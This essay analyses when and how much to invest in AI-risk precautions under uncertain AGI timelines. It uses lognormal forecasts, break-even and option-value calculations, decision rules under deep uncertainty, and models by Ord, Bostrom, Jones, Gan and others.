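Other objections concerned the fourth premise. Fergusq said that AI risk is not neglected, because large companies, universities and some governments already work on it. This matters to a donor choosing where the next thousand dollars will do the most good, but it is no reason for those companies and governments to stop. Someone else complained that a 2% chance of AGI within ten years is unfalsifiable. If the decade passes without AGI, someone who said 2% and someone who said 60% can both claim to have been right. That is true of any single forecast, including fergusq's, so the objection favours neither side.

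### When a wider range makes early arrival more likely

Chappell's 1% can be compared with actual forecasts. Most of these have a lopsided shape, which a lognormal distribution shares. This simple curve is defined by just a median and a spread, σ (sigma). With a spread of 0.5, the 80% interval runs from about half the median to about twice it. With a spread of 1, the interval runs from less than a third of the median to more than three times it.

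Suppose that a precaution takes five years to work and that the median wait for AGI is 20 years. The chance that AGI arrives first takes four steps to calculate:

1. Divide the lead time by the median: 5/20 = 0.25.
2. Take the natural logarithm, which is −1.39.
3. Divide by the spread. This gives −2.77 for a spread of 0.5 and −1.39 for a spread of 1.
4. Look up how much of a standard bell curve lies below that number. The answers are 0.3% and 8%.

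| Median wait | Spread | 80% interval | Chance of AGI within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.5 | 10.5 to 38 years | 0.3% |
| 20 years | 1 | 5.6 to 72 years | 8% |
| 5 years | 0.5 | 2.6 to 9.5 years | 50% |
| 5 years | 1 | 1.4 to 18 years | 50% |
| 3 years | 0.5 | 1.6 to 5.7 years | 85% |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.8 to 11 years | 70% |

Uncertainty about the date strengthens the case for caution only if the median estimate is later than the lead time. A wider spread moves probability away from the median in both directions, which brings the chance of arrival within the lead time closer to 50%. If the lead time is five years, doubling the spread makes arrival within it about thirty times as likely when the median is 20 years away, but less likely when the median is three years away. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and then becomes less sure should conclude that there is probably more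 time.

Someone who is less certain of the date also has more reason to start slow projects. If their median estimate for AGI is three years away, a precaution that takes five years to prepare has a 15% chance of being ready in time, and doubling the spread of their estimate raises that chance to 30%.

The result also depends on how long the precaution takes to prepare. With a median of 20 years and a spread of 1, there is about a 0.1% chance that AGI will arrive before a plan that takes one year is ready, but a 24% chance that it will arrive before a treaty that takes ten years.

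A spread of 1 is realistic. Ord's median was twelve years away when he published it, and with a spread of 1 that implies a 19% chance of AGI within five years, close to the one in five he gives. A spread of 0.5 would imply only 4%.

Chappell's 1% is also modest. A forecaster with a spread of 1 gives AGI about a 1% chance of arriving within five years even if their median is 50 years away. Someone with a median of 20 years can go below 1% only by claiming an 80% interval no wider than about 9 to 43 years, which is hard to defend given how badly people have predicted AI. But if the median is 200 years away, a spread of 1 gives only about 0.01%. Uncertainty alone doesn't produce a substantial chance of early AGI, and someone with good grounds for expecting AGI in some later century can reject Chappell's first premise.

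### Which date to plan for

If the median is 20 years and the spread is 1, a government that plans for the median would start its five-year programme in year 15, and there would be a 50% chance that AGI arrived before the government was ready. If it plans instead for the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, it has 5.6 years and must start within about seven months. With a spread of 0.5, the 10% date is 10.5 years away and the government can wait more than five years to start. Two governments with the same median forecast may therefore need to start at very different times.

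In the first case, planning for the 10% date means that the government pays for its programme more than fourteen years earlier than if it had planned for the median, with a 90% chance that AGI arrives after the date it prepared for. As a rough rule, being ready by a given date is worthwhile if the chance of AGI by then, multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent, is greater than the precaution's cost. The 10% date therefore suits a precaution that would prevent a loss ten times its cost, while one that would prevent a loss a hundred times its cost should be ready by the 1% date, which here is about two years away.

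Some precautions would not be ready if AGI arrived early. Ord gave a 10% chance of AGI within three years, before a five-year programme begun at the time could finish. Anyone using his forecast needs some faster measures, even if they work less well, while the slower ones get under way.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns policymakers against two ways of avoiding such choices. The first is to believe whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also think it credible that it won't erupt. A campaigner who treats the earliest date as settled makes the same mistake. The second is to wait until the uncertainty has gone. Ord thinks it will probably last until AGI is almost here, when there will be time only for crude emergency measures.

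Ord advises governments to hedge by putting more effort into preparing for early AGI than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. For example, a foundation that saw a one in five chance of AGI within five years might spend a third of its budget on that possibility. Ord suspects that people who already work on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date.

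If AGI comes in 2035, America will have a different president, a crash may have ruined today's leading AI companies, and American restrictions on chip exports may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. Plans tailored to present conditions may be useless by then. But slow projects can grow a great deal in that time. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members.

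Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for early AGI. The lognormal curve makes this plausible. With a median of twelve years and a spread of 1, a ten-year project has a 57% chance of finishing before AGI arrives, so it needs to be about 1.75 times as valuable as an immediate one to be the better choice. Ord thinks people's best options are often several times better than their second-best.

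### The chance of harm, and very small chances

An early date matters only if AGI would do harm, and Chappell's argument is vague on this point. His second premise is that nobody can be confident humanity would survive superintelligence. A person might say that whether they put the chance of extinction at 10% or at 0.1%. Combined with a 1% chance of arrival, the first gives a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the second a risk of 1 in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that is 8 million or 80,000 expected deaths.

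If research could remove a hundredth of the risk, it would save 80,000 lives on average in the first case and 800 in the second. Even saving 800 lives could justify a research programme costing millions of dollars, but it would not justify halting a technology that might save far more people. Chappell's conclusion is modest enough to hold even if the estimated harm is low, but a case for drastic measures needs a higher estimate.

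The same multiplication can lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose a quadrillion people might live in the future. A one in a billion chance of preventing extinction is then worth a million lives on average, which would seem to justify almost any expense. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who gets a wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money.

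A commenter on Chappell's post made a similar point. Some 1.2 billion people believe in Hinduism, including far more professors and scientists than believe that AGI is near, and the stakes are also very large if they are right. The commenter asked whether everyone therefore has to give Hinduism more than a 1% chance of being true. Another commenter answered that near-term AGI, unlike supernatural claims, doesn't conflict with a scientific view of the world. Some of the world's largest and most innovative companies are also trying to build AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments have to set priorities, and that they don't spend much time worrying about alien invasion, for example.

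Arguments from tiny probabilities also fail because they work in both directions. If a safety programme has a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction, somebody can imagine an about equally unlikely way for it to cause extinction. Nobody can say which chance is larger, so neither is a reason to act. In nearly every current forecast, the chance that AGI arrives within ten years is far higher than one in a billion. The chance that AGI would be catastrophic is much more disputed, and uncertainty about the date does not raise it.

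### What too much caution costs

Delaying AGI would also mean more deaths if AGI would save lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He considers only the interests of people now alive.

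His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it immediately kills everybody. Launching then raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.

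In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as largely a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The 97% is only the level of risk at which average life expectancy breaks even, not one that Bostrom recommends. Bostrom himself says that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. The calculation also gives no weight to future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out, and its figure of 1,400 years is a guess about a technology nobody has seen.

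In the paper's later models, safety research reduces the risk over time, and in most of them the best delay is less than ten years. A long delay is unnecessary if safety research progresses very fast, and hardly worth the deaths in the meantime if it progresses very slowly. In many cases, Bostrom thinks it best to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it, because researchers can learn most once they have the actual system to study. He adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

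Research and inspections that go on while companies keep working avoid nearly all of these costs. Bostrom's strategy even depends on early preparation, because a pause at the last moment requires people who can tell whether the system is safe and a way to stop rivals from releasing theirs. Either may take years to arrange.

Caution has political drawbacks too. Emergency powers may leave a few officials or companies in control of AI long after the emergency has passed. Warnings can also discredit the people who give them. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by a certain date, that date should pass without AGI nine times out of ten, so people who plan for it will usually look foolish if they announce it as a prediction. Ord worries that people working on AI risk may have lost much of their influence by 2035 because the changes they warned about haven't happened. He advises them to avoid claims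 that would seem discredited if AGI came late, and to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in power now.

### Deciding without exact probabilities

The calculations so far use probabilities that many people distrust. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years. Regulators can't solve this problem by ignoring possible catastrophes. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that doing so can seriously distort a cost-benefit analysis.

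An invented example shows how a government might still choose among three options. The numbers are total losses in arbitrary units, including those from the policy itself.

| Option | AGI comes early and is dangerous | AGI comes late or is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Safety programme | 40 | 5 |
| Halt AI development | 20 | 30 |

Break-even analysis calculates how likely the bad outcome would have to be for each option to be best. In this example, the safety programme has a lower expected loss than doing nothing if the chance is above 8%, and a lower expected loss than a halt if the chance is below 56%. A government that knows only that the chance is between 10% and 50% can still tell that the programme is the best option. Sunstein recommends this method where experts can agree on limits to the uncertainty, and he thinks they usually can.

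The maximin rule is to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the least bad, which requires no probabilities. Here the worst losses are 100, 40 and 30, so following the rule means choosing a halt. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule's appeal with a choice between two gambles. The first pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is plainly better.

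Gardiner applies the rule only under three conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they give up by playing safe, and the worst outcome is one they could hardly accept. He adds that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein argues that AI fails the second condition, because removing every worst case would also mean losing enormous gains in health, safety and wealth. He also observes that people once recommended the rule for nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that both examples now look badly dated.

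Minimax regret takes account of those lost gains. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option in the same circumstances. If AGI is early and dangerous, a halt is best, so doing nothing has a regret of 80 and the safety programme a regret of 20. If AGI is late or harmless, doing nothing is best, so the programme has a regret of 5 and a halt a regret of 30. Under this rule, the programme is the best choice because its largest regret is 20, compared with 30 for a halt and 80 for doing nothing.

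The choice is sensitive to the estimates. If the programme's loss in the bad case were 55 instead of 40, its largest regret would be 35 and the rule would select a halt. In a comment on *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a reader objects that minimising regret still focuses on worst cases to the point of fanaticism, and may mean giving up huge benefits or ignoring bad outcomes that are far more likely. Leaving out the least likely cases would help, but deciding which those are requires a rough judgement of probability.

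Maximin has a similar weakness when there are many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society with up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and up to a thousand lesser disasters, some of them 90% likely. If it spends everything it can on the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the disasters that will almost certainly happen. He still thinks strong protection is reasonable when a genuine catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if people then take too many precautions.

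*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way to show experts' ignorance before anyone applies a rule. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Only one of the six sides is certain to have a star, so what Lohn calls your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two comes from the three sides you haven't seen. A single estimate of 1/3, based on the sides you have seen, would not show that gap.

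For AI, Lohn would have policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A high Plausibility isn't a reason for precautions by itself, because a person who knows nothing has to give every danger a Plausibility of 100%. Lohn also admits that different ways of combining experts' answers can give very different results. The extra questions are still useful because two experts can give the same probability while knowing very different amounts. One expert who gives catastrophe a 25% chance may have 25% of the evidence for it, 75% against it, and nothing left to find out. Another may have 0.1% for it, 0.3% against it, and 99.6% unknown. Further research could change the second expert's estimate a great deal, but it would do little to change the first's.

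## Weighing action now against waiting to learn

People who expect to know more later have a reason to put off any step they can't undo. In the 1970s, economists studying what to do with forests began to measure how strong that reason is. Their method also works for AGI. The large difference is that AGI might arrive while people are still waiting to learn about it, whereas a forest's owner can usually count on still having the forest after learning more.

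### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve or develop land whose future value is still unknown. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar problem, a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future value with its average take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

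Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version with two periods. The owner of a forest can develop it now or later, but she can't turn developed land back into forest. At the start of the second period she learns what the forest is worth. Suppose that developed land earns 10 in the first period and 60 in the second. The forest earns nothing in the first period, and in the second it is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0. She can compare three plans:

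1. Develop now. This earns 10 + 60 = 70.
2. Preserve the forest now, but settle today what to do later. The forest will be worth 50 on average, which is less than 60, so she plans to develop it in the second period and earns 60.
3. Preserve the forest now and decide after learning its value. Half the time she keeps a forest worth 100, and half the time she develops it and earns 60. The average is 80.

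An owner who ignores the coming news will develop at once, because 70 is more than 60, but one who plans to use the news will wait, because 80 is more than 70. The option value is the 20 she gains by keeping the choice open until she knows more. If D and F are the second-period values of the developed land and the forest, and E stands for an average, the option value equals E[max(D, F)] − max(E[D], E[F]). It can't be negative, since she can always ignore what she learns. Fisher showed that the same quantity appears in the theory of business investment, where a firm may delay building a factory until it sees whether prices rise or fall.

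The result depends on two conditions, neither of which is safe to assume for AGI. The news must arrive whatever the owner does, which Hanemann calls "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), and she must still be able to act when it comes.

### When both choices are hard to undo

Both those who want to act now on AGI and those who want to wait can argue that they are avoiding an irreversible loss. Those who want to wait point out that governments rarely close an agency once they have created it, and that researchers can't recover years spent on work that becomes obsolete. Those who want to act answer that nobody can reverse a catastrophe. The OECD notes in its work on cost-benefit analysis that both the costs of a policy and the benefits it protects may be irreversible.

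A government therefore can't choose between acting and waiting just by deciding to keep its options open. It has to compare how likely each mistake is and how much it would lose from each. It also has to consider where its information will come from. Research is the only way to learn much of what people want to know about AI safety, such as whether a method for controlling a system works. A government that puts off all such research may know little more after waiting than it did before.

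### The break-even rule

Suppose a government can spend a fixed sum on a precaution today or later, and that work begun today would be ready before AGI arrives. Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives before the later work can take effect. This comparison leaves out costs for now.

1. Call the amount of harm that early work prevents 1.
2. Late work prevents *m* times as much if it is ready in time, because researchers will know more by then.
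3. There is only a 1 − *p* chance that it will be ready in time, so on average it prevents (1 − *p*) × *m*.
4. Waiting wins if this is more than 1, which means that *m* has to be more than 1/(1 − *p*).

| Chance that late work comes too late | How many times as effective late work must be |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |

If early work might also come too late, the rule depends on the ratio of the two chances of finishing in time. Under a forecast like Ord's, with a median of twelve years and a spread of 1, a five-year programme has an 81% chance of finishing before AGI if it starts today and 57% if it starts in five years. Late work then has to be 81/57, or about 1.4, times as effective as early work to make up for the delay.

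The cost of acting strengthens the case for waiting, because a government that waits may learn that it doesn't need to spend the money. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI would be dangerous, and that if it is, a programme costing 10 would prevent a loss of 100. Suppose also that the programme works equally well early or late, and that a government that waits will find out whether the danger is real before it decides.

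- Starting now is worth 30% × 100 − 10 = 20.
- Waiting is worth (1 − *p*) × 30% × (100 − 10), or 27 × (1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.2, waiting is worth 21.6, slightly more than starting now. At *p* = 0.5, waiting is worth only 13.5, so the government should start now. The two options are worth the same when *p* is about 0.26.

The same comparison works for any precaution. Let *r* be the chance that the danger is real, *B* the loss that the precaution would prevent, and *C* its cost. If the danger turns out not to exist, the government can stop, but by then it has lost some share *k* of the cost for good. Then:

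gain from starting now = *p* × *r* × (*B* − *C*) − (1 − *r*) × *k* × *C*

The first part is the benefit that a late start would have missed, and the second is the money wasted on a danger that didn't exist. In the example *k* was 1, because the government had to pay the whole cost upfront. If the programme cost 1 instead of 10, starting now would be better whenever *p* was above 2.4%. If it cost 25, *p* would have to be above 78%. An expensive programme can still be worth starting early if much of its cost can be recovered by stopping. If the government could recover four-fifths of the 25, the threshold would fall to 16%.

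This example assumes the news will settle the matter, which favours waiting. If the news never comes, a government that waits gives up some chance of success and gets nothing in return. It should then immediately start any programme that is worth its cost, unless *p* is zero.

### Doing some of both

Most decisions allow some spending now and some later. Researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so each further sum of money achieves less than the last. Suppose results grow with the square root of spending, so four times the money produces twice the results, and early and late work don't duplicate each other. At *p* = 0.2, with late work 1.25 times as effective, spending everything early is as good as spending everything late, and splitting the money evenly achieves 41% more.

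The best split still includes some early work even when late work is clearly more effective. If late work is twice as effective and *p* is still 0.2, the best plan spends 28% of the money early. The early share falls to about 1.5% if late work is ten times as effective, so putting off nearly everything makes sense only when late work has a very large advantage.

### What makes early work better or worse

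Ord considered how large that advantage might be in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. His main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what a distant danger will look like. A researcher might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then find that AI was not the greatest danger, or that regulation mattered more. Ordinary AI researchers might also have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. By the break-even rule, a tenfold advantage favours waiting unless *p* is above 90%.

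Ord thought other kinds of work benefited from an early start. A movement that is training the wrong specialists loses less if it changes course soon. People who study early in their careers have longer to use their skills. An early hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord thought that work on growth, or on finding a better direction, could plausibly produce ten times as much value. People, money and political influence are also useful against whatever danger appears, so the difficulty of foreseeing that danger matters less for work that builds them.

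Some research also has to happen in sequence, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least sure how much this mattered. The business examples he knew of suggested starting at most a couple of years ahead.

A donor can also save the money and spend it when the danger is clearer, but the savings have to grow fast enough to make up for the risk of being late. Over five years, they need to grow about 4.6% a year if *p* is 0.2 and 15% if *p* is 0.5. Ord expected a return of a few per cent, after inflation, from a bank or the stock market, which is probably too little in either case. He thought a young movement might grow by more than 10% a year, but only until it had reached the people easiest to interest. Growing too fast could also change its values or make it more likely to collapse.

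Two readers of the essay defended early research. One argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about doing research attracts people who like to talk. The other said that early researchers do a larger share of the total work. A third reader replied that whoever solves the easy problems first leaves harder ones for everybody else, so the effects should cancel. They do if everyone has time to finish, but if AGI might come early, somebody should solve the easy problems now, because later researchers may not get the chance.

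When Ord wrote the essay, he cited a survey in which experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and he expected most of the risk to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. Anyone who has waited since 2014 has already gained much of the benefit of waiting, because researchers can now study powerful systems directly. Dario Amodei argues that these systems have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers this a reason for optimism but says it doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on.

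Ord has since added neglectedness to his reasons for acting early. In his Forethought essay, he expects more people to work on AI safety and governance later, so an extra person achieves more now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late when choosing between fast and slow projects.

He nevertheless defends slow projects. When he began his book *The Precipice*, he was unsure whether to write it because AGI might be too close. It came out in time, and people now working on the largest risks tell him that it inspired them. If a new book takes five years and there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before it is finished, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Writing it is then the better choice if a book finished in time would be at least 1.25 times as valuable as a project that has its effect immediately. Kokotajlo's median forecast in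 March was 2030, which gave a book begun that month less than an even chance of being finished in time, so it would have had to be more than twice as valuable.

### How much to spend

The break-even rule doesn't determine the size of a precaution. The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates this from the value that American government agencies place on a life when they judge safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. His main calculation assumes that:

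- if nobody spends anything, there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone ten years from now
- no amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk
- spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the part that people can remove
- people care only about those now alive.

On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $13,400 per person per year. This would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

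He also varied the date of the danger:

| Years until the danger | Best spending per year | Total, in years of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% of GDP | 0.85 | 0.78% |
| 10 | 15.8% of GDP | 1.58 | 0.67% |
| 20 | 10.2% of GDP | 2.04 | 0.62% |

A country that expects the danger to come later should spend less each year but more in total, and it ends up safer. Moving the date from ten years away to five hardly raises annual spending, because there is less time for the spending to take effect.

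Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random values for the uncertain inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. He gives a simple test for when to spend nothing:

1. Take the value of removing all the risk that people can remove. In the main calculation this is 0.6 years of income.
2. Multiply by the share of that risk that a year's GDP would remove, which is 0.5.
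3. Multiply by the number of years available, which is 10.

The result is 3, and spending is worthwhile if the result is above 1. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3 and the best level of spending would be zero. By contrast, Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a risk of extinction that seems almost negligible, particularly if AI brings fast growth and the planner cares a lot about the future. But their planner is paying to eliminate the risk, while the people in Jones's model have to pay for work that might achieve little.

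Nobody has measured how much risk a given sum would remove, so Jones's figures for effectiveness are guesses. His model also leaves out what we might learn later, the chance of spending on the wrong targets, and any limit on how much money competent researchers could use. It supports spending far more than a token amount, but it can't show which work to do first.

### Learning while a technology spreads

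*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) does include learning in its model of how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In its main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. When it arrives, half of the sectors that use the technology can't switch back, and the damage in each sector is between one and five times its output.

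In the model, each year without a disaster lowers people's estimate of the chance that one is coming. An initial estimate of 20% falls to about 8% after 20 such years. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, this policy takes about 40 years to bring the new one to every sector when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8%.

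In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because when the gains keep growing quickly, a short delay gives up little compared with the gains still to come. Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too fast, since they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax its use more heavily in sectors where it might do more harm to the public, or let safer sectors use it freely and make the others wait.

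Like Arrow and Fisher, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed whatever they do. They acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use the technology safely, or might add to the risk, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. A harder problem for AGI is that years without serious harm, like the good record of past models, are weak evidence about systems with new abilities. Acemoglu and Lensman's model is also about using a technology that already exists, so it supports caution in deploying AI more directly than it supports slowing AI research.

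### Comparing four precautions

The table below applies the break-even rule to four measures. The costs and benefits are invented, on a scale where an AGI disaster with no precautions would cost 100. The chance that AGI is dangerous is again 30%. "Share lost" is the part of the cost that a government can't recover if it learns after two years that there is no danger.

| Measure | Lead time | Harm prevented | Cost | Share lost | Break-even *p* |
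|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | 5 years | 20 | 1 | 40% | 5% |
| Reporting and audit duties | 1 year | 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 7% |
| Readiness to pause | 2 years | 30 | 2 | 50% | 8% |
| A pause now | None | 50 | 20 | 50% | 78% |

Suppose the alternative is to decide in two years' time. The delay does harm only if AGI arrives in the gap between the date when an early start would have been ready and the date when a late start would be. That is the *p* to compare with the break-even figure, and a single forecast gives each measure a different one. With a spread of 1, the chances are:

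| Measure | *p* if the median is 12 years | *p* if the median is 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | 10% | 11% |
| Reporting and audit duties | 8% | 36% |
| Readiness to pause | 10% | 27% |
| A pause now | 4% | 34% |

Dividing *p* by the break-even figure gives the harm that an early start prevents for each unit of cost it risks wasting. Someone with the twelve-year median should put research first, at about 2.1, followed by readiness to pause at 1.2 and reporting duties at just over 1. With the three-year median, the order of these three reverses, with reporting duties at 4.9, readiness at 3.2 and research at 2.2. The ratio for research barely changes because a five-year programme would probably be too late even if it began today. A pause now comes last in both cases, with a ratio below 1.

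Technical safety research is the measure that loses the most value when aimed at the wrong targets. If two more years of progress would make the same research 10% more effective, someone whose median estimate for AGI is twelve years away should wait, while someone whose median is three years away should still start. But if all of it were postponed, governments wouldn't know how much safety a month of research produces, which they need to know for any decision about a pause.

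Gan's paper shows why that figure matters. He models an AI company that divides its computing between customers, developing stronger models and safety research. The starting point is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which development takes 18 months at full speed, from automated coding to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually everything, and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A government makes two promises: to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling, and to delay development by no more than a year so that a rival can't catch up. Whether it can keep both depends on the following steps:

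1. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
2. With all the company's computing devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, which makes about 17 months in total.
3. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay.
4. If research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, even 30 months are not enough.

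No rule can then keep both promises, and nobody has measured how productive the research really is.

In the table, reporting and audit duties prevent little harm directly, but the other measures depend on them. Gan compares six ways of slowing a company down, and a regulator can enforce them only if it can observe something inside the company, such as how it uses its computing or which model its researchers work with. A limit on danger requires outside assessors to estimate the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman's taxes require a regulator that knows roughly where the harm would fall. Reporting duties also improve the information available while waiting, which makes it less risky to put off the more burdensome measures.

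**Readiness to pause** means having the legal powers, inspectors and agreements that would let companies stop quickly and together. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months, because AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. A government that started preparing only when the danger became obvious would have far less than the two years it needs.

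It would also have to decide beforehand what companies do during the pause. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows more than four times as fast if the computing freed by the pause goes to safety research than if all computing goes to customers. In the plan he studies most, the company does only safety research for a year and then follows its original development path. Its computing quadruples during that year, so development then needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Even if research is only 69% as productive as he assumes, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of their services over five years.

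These results come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, which Gan doesn't claim to have tested. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, as one of those judgements implies. He also assumes that companies comply with the pause, that computing keeps growing during it, and that what researchers learn from today's models still protects people from later ones. Because his pauses begin only after AI has automated coding, the results support being ready to pause more than pausing today.

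**A pause now** has the shortest lead time but costs far more than the other measures. Its break-even figure depends heavily on how easily people could end the pause. If a government could lift it after losing only a fifth of the cost, the figure would fall from 78% to 31%, and someone with the three-year median would have a reason to pause at once. The lower figure also depends on people learning enough during the pause to know when to lift it.

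How much we would lose by pausing AI depends on the benefits it would bring. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) calculates the one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. People who still value extra income highly as they get richer should accept a risk of up to 33%. People who value extra income much less as they get richer should accept no more than about 2%, since they would rather live longer than own more. But if AI also halved death rates, even they should accept a risk of about 25%. Jones compares having AI with having no AI at all, so these limits apply to giving it up entirely. A pause of a year or two would sacrifice much less.

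The chance that AGI is dangerous matters even more to the case for a pause than the date does. If that chance is 75% instead of 30%, the break-even figure for pausing now falls from 78% to 11%, and someone with the three-year median should pause. If the chance is 5%, no date is early enough to justify a pause. Two people with the same timeline can therefore apply the same rule and disagree about whether to pause.

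## Evidence that could narrow the range of dates

A government that delays a decision until it knows more has to work out what evidence it is waiting for. New evidence about AI appears every week, but much of it would look the same whether AGI were three or thirty years away.

### When evidence is worth having

Evidence helps someone choose between two views only if it is more likely on one than on the other. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to a fast view, on which AI soon speeds up AI research enough to bring AGI within a few years. She gives 70% to a slow view, on which AGI takes decades. She then sees a result that was four times as likely on the fast view:

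1. She writes her probabilities as odds, 30 to 70.
2. She multiplies the first number by four, which gives 120 to 70.
3. The chance of the fast view is now 120/190, or 63%.

Even an impressive result would have left her at 30% if it was equally likely on both views. In November, Mowshowitz reported in thezvi's *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anyone who thought AI was decades away from such a result should change their mind a good deal. Naam has less reason to, because he already thought AI did best on clear-cut tasks, and this proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

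A result also has to be able to change a decision. Suppose a programme would prevent a loss of 100 if the fast view is right and nothing if it is wrong. A test comes out positive 80% of the time if the fast view is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. A positive result raises the probability of the fast view from 30% to 63%, and a negative one lowers it to about 10%.

| Cost of the programme | Without the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Value of the test |
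|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Start | Start | Start | 0 |
| 40 | Don't start | Start | Don't start | 8.8 |
| 70 | Don't start | Don't start | Don't start | 0 |

In the middle row, the test comes out positive 38% of the time, and the programme is then worth about 63 − 40 = 23, so the test is worth 8.8 on average. In the other two rows, the government would do the same thing whatever the result. Evidence about dates is therefore worth most for expensive measures that are close to worthwhile. A government can start cheap measures, such as reporting duties, without waiting for that evidence.

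### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published two attempts to find informative questions in advance. The first was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks on it. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

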